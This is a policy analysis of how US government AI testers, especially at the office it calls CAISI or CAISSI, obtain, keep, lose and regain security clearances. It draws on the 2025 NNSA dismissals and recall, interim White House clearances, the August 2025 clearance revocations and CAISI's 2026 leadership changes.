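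The council counts people in the Defense Department who are eligible for classified information but have no access to it. This group includes some people who have left the department but whose eligibility is still on file. They are among those the department could bring back most quickly, but the council does not say how many of them there are. The count excludes NSA and three other intelligence agencies in the department.

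Returns seem to go less smoothly than transfers. In the 2024 survey, 44% of agencies said that the reform had made returns faster, compared with 60% for transfers. In the earlier survey, 11 agencies told GAO that the databases lacked details such as the final decision on a person or whether she had a break in service. Missing records of breaks matter more for a returning tester than for someone who moves directly between agencies, because the length of the tester's break determines how much new vetting she needs. OPM offers to apply the transfer and return rules for other agencies, which could help an office that rarely handles such cases, but OPM would still need accurate dates.

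A former tester who returns in 2029 could be cleared in a few weeks if her agency treats her much like a transfer. If she needs a full investigation, a better estimate is the five to eight months that a first Top Secret clearance takes. Neither estimate includes a polygraph or SCI approval. The delay in clearing returning staff may matter most for bringing back departed experts, but it may also be the delay with the least data. ODNI could start to fill this gap by having agencies report returns separately, as they already do for transfers.

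## Cases of cleared staff dismissed, recalled, fast-tracked or stripped of access

No agency publishes how long returning staff wait, but in one case, in February 2025, NNSA dismissed well over a hundred people who help run the nuclear weapons programme and had most of them back at work within eight days. Other episodes from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly a president can grant or revoke access to classified information. At CAISSI, though, clearances seem to have mattered less than leadership, money and permission to hire.

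### NNSA's dismissals and recall

On January 27, 2025, NNSA received a list of about 300 probationary employees. Probation usually applies to new hires, but the list also included long-serving officials who had recently become supervisors or senior executives. On February 11, President Trump ordered agencies to begin large-scale staff cuts, and two days later NNSA dismissed about 300 people, according to *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025).

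The dismissals came late on a Thursday, and some employees lost access to their email before they learned of them and could not get into their offices on Friday morning, according to an AP story in the Los Angeles Times (2025). About 30% of the cuts were at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where staff reassemble warheads and need the highest clearances. Many of those dismissed held Q clearances, and NNSA's human resources department was not involved in the decision, according to a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA.

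Natter (2025) reported in *Dismissed nuclear bomb specialists recalled by Energy Department* that the department was trying to get dismissed staff back by Friday. That night NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, rescinded all but 28 of the dismissals with immediate effect, according to BreakingNews.ie. A week later, in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked for an explanation, she said that NNSA had rescinded 150 of 177 termination notices and that those employees had returned to work (NNSA, 2025). The other 27 dismissals stood, including those of ten program analysts, two engineers and two public affairs specialists.

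It is unclear how many people NNSA dismissed. Press estimates ranged from 300 to 400, roughly twice the number of notices in Robbins's letter. Some employees heard that they had lost their jobs but never received written notice, according to NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025). This may explain part of the gap, but not why Robbins's message cancelling the dismissals reportedly went to more than 300 people.

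The employees lost their access when NNSA shut them out, but dismissal alone does not end eligibility. NNSA could not have reinvestigated 150 people in eight days, so it must have relied on their existing clearances. They had been away for only days, so the 24-month limit on absences did not apply.

Difficulty reaching people slowed the recall. In many cases NNSA had no personal contact details for the staff it wanted back, according to The Hill's *Trump administration reverses nuclear agency firings*, and some could no longer read their work email. An agency that expects to need its testers again could avoid this problem by asking for a home address and telephone number on their last day.

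NNSA also had to worry about what dismissed staff knew and still had. Two employees told NPR they still had their work laptops, which contained no classified information. Markey asked what security assessments NNSA had made before dismissing people. Robbins replied that officials had considered each post's immediate importance to national security, and that people with clearances must protect secrets even after leaving the job. She did not describe any separate assessment of the risk of dismissing so many cleared people at once.

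Some employees may have returned unwillingly or not for long. One asked NPR why anybody would want these jobs, which are demanding and not especially well paid. Representative Don Beyer said a worker had told him NNSA fired her, paused her dismissal and then fired her again. Exchange Monitor, a nuclear industry trade publication, reported that Senator Martin Heinrich wondered why experts would go back after such treatment. By February 20, 153 employees had asked to leave under the government's deferred resignation programme, slightly more than the number whose dismissals NNSA had cancelled.

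NNSA had excluded 503 posts from that buyout programme because losing the staff would endanger national security or public safety and the jobs take so much training. The posts were held by 374 agents who transport nuclear weapons and materials, 122 engineers and managers working on naval reactors, and seven leaders of nuclear emergency teams. A government that regarded classified AI testing as equally hard to rebuild could exclude its testers from buyouts in the same way, though they could still resign without one.

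NNSA's recall is close to the best case for a later administration trying to bring back cleared staff. The staff had current records, their posts still existed, and the people in charge wanted them back within a day. A tester returning in 2029 after three years in industry would have none of these advantages. The recall shows that a government can undo a mistaken dismissal almost at once if it acts before people find other work.

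### Immediate clearances for White House staff

A president can quickly clear people who haven't finished vetting, as Trump did three weeks before the NNSA dismissals. His *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (2025), signed on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, directed the White House Counsel to draw up a list of staff in the Executive Office of the President. Everyone on the list immediately received interim Top Secret clearance with SCI access for up to six months, along with access to the buildings and computers they needed for their jobs.

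The White House Counsel could add names later or withdraw anyone's interim clearance, and the memorandum gave nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. It set no limit on the number of people and did not require them to have submitted a questionnaire or passed any initial checks. Ordinary policy, by contrast, reserves temporary SCI access for emergencies and other exceptional circumstances.

Trump said that the Biden administration had created a backlog that kept new staff from doing their work, and that he was clearing it. The FBI, which investigates White House appointees, did have hundreds of applications waiting. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, this was partly because Trump's transition team had taken about a month after the election to sign the agreements the FBI needed before it could start. A campaign that signed early and submitted names before the election,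 as the 2004 law allows, would have less need for such a memorandum.

Orpett (2025) noted in the legal publication Lawfare that the people on the list received the highest level of clearance without a full investigation. A former official told CNN that skipping the vetting process was dangerous and "stupid". Without a full investigation, officials might learn of a person's large debts, undisclosed foreign contacts or past mishandling of secrets only after that person had spent months reading intelligence.

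A commentary in Defense One (2025) objected that Trump had punished people he disliked and created a shortcut for people he favoured on the same day. He had revoked the clearances of about 50 people, most of them former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. This political objection would be weaker against a later president who used the same power for engineers chosen for their skills, but the security objection would still apply in full.

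A president could use a similar memorandum to restart classified AI testing. If the president signed it on January 20, 2029, with the same six-month limit, the testers' access would expire on July 20, and their full clearances might not be ready by then.

| Time needed for full clearance, starting January 20, 2029 | Decision | Gap after interim access ends |
|---|---|---|
| 148 days (government-wide average, fastest 90%) | Mid-June | None |
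| 243 days (contractor average, all cases) | Late September | About two months |
| Nine to twelve months (planning estimate for a specialist with foreign ties) | October 2029 to January 2030 | Three to six months |

The president could avoid the gap by renewing the interim clearances or making them last a year. He would also have to extend the order beyond the White House, because the 2025 memorandum covered only the president's own staff and NSA can ordinarily refuse to honour another agency's interim clearance. To make the order useful for AI testing, he would have to name the offices that must admit the testers and specify which files they may see.

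He could reduce the danger by limiting what new testers see. For example, an engineer without full vetting might work on the classified cyber benchmark, but not on a list of weaknesses in the government's own secret networks. Former testers would also be safer than newcomers, because investigators have already examined most of their lives.

### Clearances revoked in August 2025

The system of investigations, decisions and appeals rests largely on executive orders, and Trump has claimed the authority to grant and revoke access outside it. In March 2025 he ended access to classified information for people including Kamala Harris, Antony Blinken and the lawyer Mark Zaid. His only stated reason, in the White House's *Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information from Specified Individuals* (2025), was that their access was no longer in the national interest. Tulsi Gabbard,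 then Director of National Intelligence, was also revoking clearances, and ODNI's *First 100 Days* (2025) lists this among her achievements.

Most of these people had already left government, but in August the revocations reached people who still worked there. On August 19 Gabbard posted a memo on X revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials, and said Trump had directed it. She accused them of politicising intelligence, failing to protect classified information or failing to meet professional standards, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials* (2025). Neither the memo nor her post gave evidence for these claims, as Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025) noted.

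Barnes and Haberman reported in the New York Times that at least three of the 37 were senior officials who lost their jobs along with their clearances. One was Vinh Nguyen, an NSA mathematician. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen*, he had been the agency's first chief responsible AI officer and its chief data scientist for operations, and had led its adoption of AI in intelligence and cybersecurity.

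NSA's acting director, Lieutenant General William Hartman, personally asked Gabbard to spare Nguyen, but she refused, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From Acting NSA Director to Not ‘Purge’ Top Mind*. The Times found no evidence that Nguyen had mishandled secrets or done poor work, but conservative media had drawn attention to his part in the intelligence agencies' analysis of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

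Nguyen mainly built and deployed AI systems and did not test commercial models as CAISI does. But ten months later the White House made NSA's director responsible for deciding which commercial models have dangerous hacking abilities. By then the agency had lost one of the few people who had spent years on both AI and secret intelligence work. Nguyen is now a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

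House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Gabbard in September about the loss of such expertise. They said one of the 37 had been leading NSA's work on AI. They asked whether she had consulted the heads and security officials of the agencies concerned, and whether the 37 had received the notice and chance to appeal that the ordinary rules generally provide.

At least one of the 37 says he got none of this. Harry Hannah, a retired CIA analyst who was working for a contractor, learned of the revocation when a friend wrote to him about the list. Officials had told his company to end his access, and he lost his job. A year later, he wrote in *Purged by Tweet*, published by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, that nobody in government had contacted him since. He had not worked on the 2016 assessment and did not know why he was on the list. Hannah is a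 fierce critic of the administration and can speak only for himself, but his account fits the lack of evidence in Gabbard's memo.

Zaid, who had lost his own clearance in March, called the August decisions unlawful and argued that publishing the names might breach the Privacy Act. In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard’s Abuse and Politicization* (Warner, 2025), Senator Mark Warner accused Gabbard of recklessly abusing the clearance process. He had introduced a bill to set standards for clearances and prevent political abuse.

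The courts offer some protection, but slowly. Zaid sued over the revocation of his clearance, and on December 23, 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked it. Judges generally may not second-guess a prediction that someone is a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, this judge held that they may review how the government revoked a clearance, and that Zaid would probably succeed on several claims because he had received no individual process.

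Zaid got his eligibility back in January 2026, about ten months after Trump's memorandum, and the government appealed, according to the ABA Journal's *Whistleblower lawyer says his security clearance has been restored*. Those ten months are longer than the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance.

The ruling might not help a tester on the government's staff. Zaid is a private lawyer, and the judge grouped his case with others in which the government had punished lawyers for representing its opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the government can still revoke his clearance for independent reasons. A tester could argue that she too had received no fair process, but she would have to establish her own claim, and she might not get her old job back even if she won.

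A revocation can also make it harder to return than a resignation would. For the 37, the usual year of ineligibility ended in August 2026. A later president could restore their access, just as Trump removed it, but until then their security files would count against them.

Millions of people are under continuous vetting, and the August list of revocations named only 37, many of whom had left government years before. The average tester therefore has little reason to expect the same treatment. The risk is greater for people who have worked on politically disputed questions, as Nguyen had in 2016, and AI testing has become more politically disputed since then. Testers who stay in their posts keep their access only as long as the president and the Director of National Intelligence allow it.

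### CAISSI's leadership and publications in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISSI, then called CAISI. He left after four days, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). The White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

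Commerce gave a milder account. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction and thanked Burns for being willing to serve. By this account, Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department chose Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Neither account gives a problem with Burns's clearance as the reason.

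Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office three weeks earlier, also became acting director of CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November, according to the AP story carried by ABC News.

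In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross halted CAISI's public assessments. They also had it take down its announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI's staff kept testing models and working with other agencies.

Some assessments appeared again in July, but Khanna complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study them. By November the AP was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether.

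Money and hiring are even tighter constraints. If each employee cost an illustrative $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's entire $10 million budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing, so the office has little room to expand. On September 30, 2026, NIST still listed none of its six teams as hiring.

### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a report in The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISSI. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with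 Commerce. In November, former officials described to the AP informal reporting to a White House office, which may be part of the same change.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that would embarrass technology companies. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could make CAISSI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible because the office had lost influence to officials with better access to the president, and June's national security memorandum had left it out. OpenAI had been urging the administration to give the office more resources and responsibilities, and a supporter in the White House could help the office get them.

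Depending on a single patron would be risky, however. The administration removed Cairncross in November, about five weeks after news of the planned move, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A larger budget would also need approval from Congress, which Democrats were due to control from January 2027. Democrats such as Khanna were already asking why CAISI had stopped publishing, so they might attach conditions to new funding or ask for protection from White House interference.

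### Whether clearances were holding CAISSI back

Clearance delays do not appear to have been the limiting factor at CAISSI in 2026. Faster vetting would have done little to solve the problems that people in and around the office described.

| Problem | Who could fix it | Would faster clearances help? |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent director | Commerce and the White House | Only if a chosen candidate was waiting for one |
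| No teams hiring | Commerce | No |
| Budget of $10 million | Congress and the president | No |
| Limits on publication | The White House | No |
| Minor role in classified cyber testing | The president, or NSA by agreement | Partly, since staff would need clearances to take a larger role |

CAISI does not publish how many of its staff have clearances, so some could be waiting for access to NSA's benchmark without this being publicly known. Clearances cannot delay new recruits at CAISI, because it has no jobs to fill. CISA, by contrast, has permission to hire, and its recruits are already waiting for clearances.

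CAISI could end up in CISA's position if a later government gave it money and told it to grow. If Congress doubled the budget and the office hired 30 engineers for classified work, clearances would become the main source of delay. Recruiting would take the first few months, and the engineers would then wait five to eight months for a Top Secret clearance at recent average speeds. The office could lose less time by starting new staff on unclassified tests, which make up most of its known work.

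### Jay Clayton's control over both clearances and AI policy

Other than the president, the official with the most power to shorten that wait is Jay Clayton, who is also in charge of much of the administration's AI policy. As Director of National Intelligence, he sets vetting policy for people in national security jobs, according to the Performance Accountability Council. On October 4, 2026, Trump named him head of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

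Clayton took on a third role in November, becoming acting National Cyber Director while Cairncross's chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. The NSA director has to consult the National Cyber Director about which models cross the classified threshold. For now, Clayton advises on that question, coordinates AI policy and sets the rules for clearing the people who test the models.

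Scott Kupor is in a similar position. He directs OPM, which sets the rules on suitability for federal jobs, and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Between them, they could remove several obstacles to rebuilding a testing team. Clayton could relax the seven-year limit on old investigations for returning AI experts, refuse to approve extra requirements that slow their transfer, or rule in their favour when an agency will not accept their clearances. Kupor could try to speed up the separate suitability decision.

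Clayton also holds the office that Gabbard used to revoke 37 clearances at Trump's direction. If the White House disliked a classified test result, the testers would be arguing with a task force whose head could end their access. There is no public evidence that Clayton has threatened to do this. But testers may be less willing to report bad news if they think they could lose their clearances for it, and outsiders could not easily tell because the results are secret.

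## Ways to remain cleared after leaving a government testing post

A tester who leaves CAISSI can stay cleared if another organisation sponsors her, which she should arrange before her last day. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require an agency to end a person's enrolment in continuous vetting when she stops working for the government, so Commerce cannot keep her enrolled in case a later administration wants her back. If she moves straight to another cleared job, her new sponsor takes over the vetting and she has no break in service. The standards treat a move from a federal job to a contractor as a transfer, and ClearanceJobs expects such moves to generally go smoothly.

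Her access to CAISSI's classified files ends in any case, unless she comes back to work for CAISSI part-time.

| Arrangement | Sponsor | Classified access | AI testing | Main conflict of interest | How the administration could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Energy Department | For laboratory work | Yes, especially nuclear | Dependence on the department's money | Cut the project |
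| Federally funded research centre | Usually the Defense Department | For assigned projects | If an agency orders it | Dependence on the sponsoring agency | Withdraw the task |
| Cleared contractor | Agency behind the contract | For that contract | If the contract covers it | Company may also serve developers | End the contract |
| AI developer with a cleared facility | Agency behind the contract | For that contract | Mostly of its own models | Salary and shares | End the contract |
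| Special government employee | Hiring agency | For assigned tasks | Yes | Outside employer | End the appointment |
| Temporary assignment to an agency | Receiving agency | For assigned tasks | Yes | Home institution | End the assignment |
| Reserve commission | Military service | If her duties require it | Not in Detachment 201's stated role | Civilian employer's defence business | Reassign or discharge her |

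In all seven cases, the government could also revoke her eligibility by name, as it did to 37 people in August 2025.

### Laboratories, research centres and contractors

An Energy Department weapons laboratory is the natural choice for someone who tests what models know about nuclear weapons. The department's laboratories take part in the TRAINS Taskforce, so she might work on some of the same tests. She would work for a contractor, so buyouts and dismissals aimed at federal employees would not directly affect her.

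A cyber specialist might prefer a federally funded research and development centre. A university or non-profit usually runs such a centre, but a federal agency decides most of its work. She would test AI models there only if an agency paid for the tests.

A former government tester who joins a commercial contractor keeps her clearance as long as a contract requires it. A company can build evaluations with CAISSI, as Scale AI did with the chemistry test that FedScoop covered in October 2026. But if that work does not require classified information, it gives the company no reason to sponsor her clearance.

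According to a forum post on the recruitment site ClearanceJobs (*Security Clearance Process*), the Energy Department withdraws the eligibility of people who take deferred resignation around the time their administrative leave begins. The Defense Department tells its staff to keep following the reporting rules for cleared people during that leave. If the post is right, an NNSA weapons specialist who waits until her leave to look for a new sponsor will already have lost her eligibility, although another agency should be able to accept it within 24 months.

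### AI developers

A developer can sponsor a former tester only if it has a facility clearance and classified work for her to do. She would then have closer access to its models than CAISSI gets, but she would be judging the products of the company that pays her. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. Even excellent work by a cleared employee might not solve that problem.

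Under federal ethics law, a CAISSI engineer who is negotiating for a job with a developer generally may not work on tests that affect the developer's finances. After she joins, she can still test models inside the company, but she may never represent it to the government on a specific matter, such as a testing agreement, in which she played a substantial part as an official.

An administration can turn against a particular developer. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If a developer loses its classified contracts, its staff no longer need access, even though such a label is not a finding about any employee's trustworthiness. But intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic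 on Mythos, so a dispute with one department does not necessarily end all of a company's classified work.

### Part-time and temporary government work

A tester could leave her full-time post and return as a special government employee, a temporary or part-time official who may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period. Commerce would still sponsor her clearance, and she could keep working on CAISSI's classified tests. If she also worked for an AI developer, criminal law would bar her from tests that affect the developer's finances unless the agency granted a waiver. CAISSI's leaders would have to want her back, which makes this option unlikely for someone who leaves in protest.

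The Intergovernmental Personnel Act offers a similar route for people at universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, including federally funded research centres. An agency can borrow them for up to two years and extend the assignment by two more. Employees of AI companies are not eligible. A tester who has joined a university could return to CAISSI this way, with Commerce sponsoring her clearance.

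The act also lets CAISSI lend a tester to a university while she remains a federal employee, so her vetting would continue even if she had no need for classified access there. She must agree to return to federal service afterward for as long as the assignment lasted, so this only suits someone who wants a temporary break from the office.

The Army's Detachment 201 gives technology executives part-time commissions in the Army Reserve. Its first four members joined in June 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Palantir's and Meta's chief technology officers, OpenAI's former chief research officer, and Kevin Weil, who has since left his job as OpenAI's chief product officer, according to Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*. Three more executives joined in June 2026, after the Army cut about a year from its commissioning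 process, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Faster commissioning does not show that the Army can clear people faster.

Few testers would qualify for the U.S. Army's Executive Innovation Corps. The Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* describes members as executives who advise senior leaders, not as people who run evaluations. Members' employers may also sell to the Defense Department. Officials said that members would take no part in contract decisions, but there was almost no systematic oversight of this, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025).

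An ordinary reserve unit with cleared posts would suit an engineer better, especially if she joined while still at CAISSI. Under the 2024 vetting standards, a person can have ties to several agencies, with one responsible for her continuous vetting. If she left Commerce, the Army would take over her vetting without a break. These rules take effect only when the government's databases can manage multiple ties, and the main computer system for the reform has had long delays. She would still have only one eligibility, so she could lose her access everywhere if the responsible agency revoked it.

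### The proposal to use research centres as assessors

In a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu, one of its policy fellows, proposes giving federally funded research centres a regular role in classified AI testing. She suggests the four centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and argues that the Defense Department could assign them the work through its existing agreements with them.

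The text also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, and sets out five steps:

1. NSA, the Treasury and CISA write the classified benchmark, as Executive Order 14409 already requires.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre's staff test the model on isolated, secure computers and save the complete logs.
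4. They send the department a classified report that rates the model against each standard as over the threshold, under it or undetermined.
5. NSA's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

Liu argues that the centres would have no stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and federal agencies, not developers, fund them. She models her proposal on FedRAMP, the government's security review of cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk. Cloud companies generally hire those assessors, so the assessors depend on them. Under Liu's proposal, the assessors would depend on the government instead.

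All four centres have sponsors among the agencies that carry out the order. Liu counts this as an advantage because the working relationships already exist. But the Defense Department, which includes NSA, would assign the tests, pay for them and receive the reports. NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so a researcher there who thought NSA had misjudged a model would be contradicting the agency her centre depends on.

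Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but considers them a significant improvement on letting NSA both help set the standard and apply it. The centres would probably catch some mistakes, such as a badly configured model or careless scoring. They would be less able to correct a badly placed threshold, because their job would be to apply the benchmark rather than question it. The saved logs may be the most valuable part of the plan, because a later administration could have cleared staff read them and check whether NSA's director had followed the evidence.

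Liu expects the extra step to require more coordination between agencies. She does not estimate how many days it would add, but she considers the gain in credibility worth the delay. Even a week would be a serious loss if it came out of the 30 days for which the government can have a covered model. However, the order lets developers ask about a model while it is still under development, so some of the delay could come before the 30 days begin.

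Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, several times CAISSI's whole budget. She gives a hypothetical staffing estimate of 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows for the Defense Department's centres.

About 20 to 30 of those staff-years would go to 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly one staff-year each. Finishing one evaluation in 30 days would take about 12 people working full time, so the team could handle about two models at once, barely enough for the number Liu expects.

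She rejects CAISSI for this role because it lacks the money and staff to work at that speed, and because the order keeps authority with national security agencies. Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would have Commerce sponsor its own research centre. Testers could then leave CAISSI without relying on the Defense Department, but the Commerce Secretary would have influence over both organisations.

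### Proposals for a cleared reserve

Other proposals would keep former staff in continuous vetting even if they took uncleared jobs. A January 2024 study by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Defense Department, recommended letting people sponsor their own continuous vetting, which cost DCSA $72 a year per person, according to ClearanceJobs' *Defense Innovation Board Makes Security Recommendations* (2024).

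*The nation needs a 'security clearance ready reserve'*, a 2025 commentary in Defense One, supports the idea and puts the price of a Top Secret investigation at $5,410. Keeping a tester enrolled for four years would cost $288 at the board's figure, about 5% of that price, though following up on alerts could cost more. The commentary also argues that staying in touch with former staff would make them harder for foreign spies to recruit. Its author has a personal interest in the proposal, having volunteered to help run the reserve.

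Neither proposal is policy, and the 2024 vetting standards forbid what both recommend. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of OPM issued those standards and could change them without Congress. The president might also have to amend the executive orders that limit clearances to people with a foreseeable need and limit continuous vetting to people who work for the government or want to. A reserve for AI testers would be easier to justify if the government named the tests it expected to need them for.

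Members would have to accept government checks on their finances and police records while working for employers that do no classified work. Some AI researchers would refuse. Those who agreed could avoid a new investigation when they returned, but they would still need a job offer, SCI approval and perhaps a polygraph.

Congress has also ordered a study of giving veterans five years to return to cleared work, but Kyzer (2026), in *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work*, notes that this is not yet policy. She describes the wider vetting reform as moving towards three years for everyone, which may refer to the 36-month threshold for the lightest checks and not to the five-year limit that GAO describes. Kyzer would like people to be able to maintain their own eligibility outside cleared jobs.

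Recent AI measures do little to speed up clearances. The White House told OPM in Executive Order 14409 to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force within 60 days, but the order does not mention clearances. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has eleven sections on AI and another on a technology fellowship, but none of its section headings refers to faster clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2026, but that step did not make it law.

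### How much expertise could survive outside CAISSI

CAISSI is likely to have few cleared testers, and most of them could probably remain cleared if they wanted to and found sponsors in time. Liu's proposed programme alone would need about as many people as CAISSI's entire budget could employ. Without such a programme, testers would have to find separate jobs, and some would keep their clearances by doing work that has little to do with AI.

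Nuclear specialists are the most likely to stay cleared, because the weapons laboratories need people who understand warheads whether or not anyone is testing AI models. Cyber specialists also have several possible sponsors. However, skill in testing frontier models would become outdated before a clearance lapsed. An engineer who spends three years protecting military networks may return with valid Top Secret eligibility but little experience of the latest models.

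Outside teams could not easily match CAISSI's access to unreleased models, because developers made their agreements with CAISSI and can refuse to work with anyone else. It is also unclear who could test models under Executive Order 14409. The government had still not published its framework on October 13, 2026 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Former testers would be harder to lose all at once if they worked for different sponsors. To remove them, an administration would have to cancel projects at the Energy Department, the Defense Department and several companies, or revoke clearances person by person. A later government could then bring a few back by transfer, perhaps within weeks. They could train new staff and run classified tests on open-weight models while officials negotiated with developers for access to unreleased ones.

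## Whether keeping a clearance is a reason to stay in post

A tester who wants to leave government but has no other sponsor must choose between staying and losing her access. For most testers, the clearance is a weak reason to stay until a new president takes office in January 2029, because they could probably regain their eligibility within weeks of returning and a later government might not want them back. But it can be a good reason to stay a few more months if that lets a tester finish getting her first clearance or keeps her within the time limit for an easy return.

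### The argument for staying

A tester who stays can begin classified work as soon as a government asks for it. If she leaves, the government must clear her again or clear a newcomer, which takes five to eight months on average. In a crisis, a dangerous model could be in wide use before anyone with the right skills had access to the evidence about it. A tester who stays could also train new colleagues and help write less sensitive versions of classified findings for them to use while they wait for their own clearances.

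Nobody appears to have published the argument that keeping a clearance is a reason to stay in post. The reasons that career advisers and former officials give for staying concern expertise and influence. In early 2025 a federal employee with almost four years' experience in AI policy asked 80,000 Hours whether to remain in government. The adviser replied in *Ask a career advisor* that staying "could be worth it", because the government had few people who understood AI and its risks and might soon have fewer. She added that the employee should not stay if the job became unbearable, and suggested several think tanks. She did not mention clearances, and her reasoning applies equally to people who have never held one.

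Expertise has become scarcer since then. The public policy scholar Don Moynihan reports in *Trauma, Not Dignity* that the federal workforce shrank by about 280,000 people, or 12.1%, between January 2025 and August 2026. Most of those who left resigned or retired. AI testers have very marketable skills, and Moynihan argues that people with such skills were more likely to accept the government's offers to leave because they expected to find other work.

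The Commerce Department has also laid off staff, including some at NIST. Sources warned in Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) that the department was losing knowledge it needed to carry out the president's AI policy. Charles Kupperman, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, raised a similar concern about the intelligence agencies in Good Morning America's *Federal government buyouts threaten U.S. national security, ex-officials say*, asking how the administration planned to replace the abilities of highly trained officials who took buyouts.

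Other writers have argued that good people should stay to restrain a bad government. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) reviews the advice commentators gave federal officials after the 2016 election. Some said that responsible people had a duty to serve, and others warned that less experienced and less principled people would replace those who left. The risk of bad replacements is serious in classified testing, where outsiders cannot check the results. Clearance delays reduce this risk slightly, because an unsuitable replacement may also have to wait for a clearance, but officials could choose someone who already has one.

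### Replies to the argument

Eight months is a sixth of a presidential term. Even if a new administration had to clear every tester from the beginning, it would have more than three years left to use them, and the testers could run unclassified tests while they waited. This reply is weaker if the administration needs classified results in its first few months.

Former staff may also avoid most of the wait. *Resign or Be Fired?* (2025), a guide for federal employees from Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, says some agencies reactivate the clearances of people who return soon enough.

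A willing president could grant temporary access at once. A former executive at the CIA and NSA defends this practice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, arguing that a new administration cannot leave important White House posts empty for six or seven months. But he distinguishes between accepting a known risk and choosing not to find out about it. He cites a report that one presidential aide worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process. A president who cleared AI testers this way would need to make sure the investigations followed.

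Staying does not guarantee access either, since a tester could put up with two bad years to protect her clearance and still lose it. Some serving officials lost their jobs because Gabbard revoked their clearances in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, prevents the board that hears federal employees' appeals from reviewing the merits of clearance decisions. Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections* reports that Trump has also signed an order removing job protections from certain federal employees. It is unclear whether the order covers any AI testers.

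None of these sources directly addresses the clearance argument. The comparison with a presidential term and the point about revocation are inferences from official waiting times and the events of 2025.

Advisers to people with clearances usually suggest taking the clearance to another job. One ClearanceJobs writer tells federal employees to start looking for cleared work as early as possible, while still in government. A tester who follows this advice avoids the delay without staying in post. Even a lapsed clearance can help her find work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, advertised for a *US/National Security Specialist* with a prior clearance and at least three years in US intelligence or defence, at up to $240,000 a year.

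### When the clearance justifies staying

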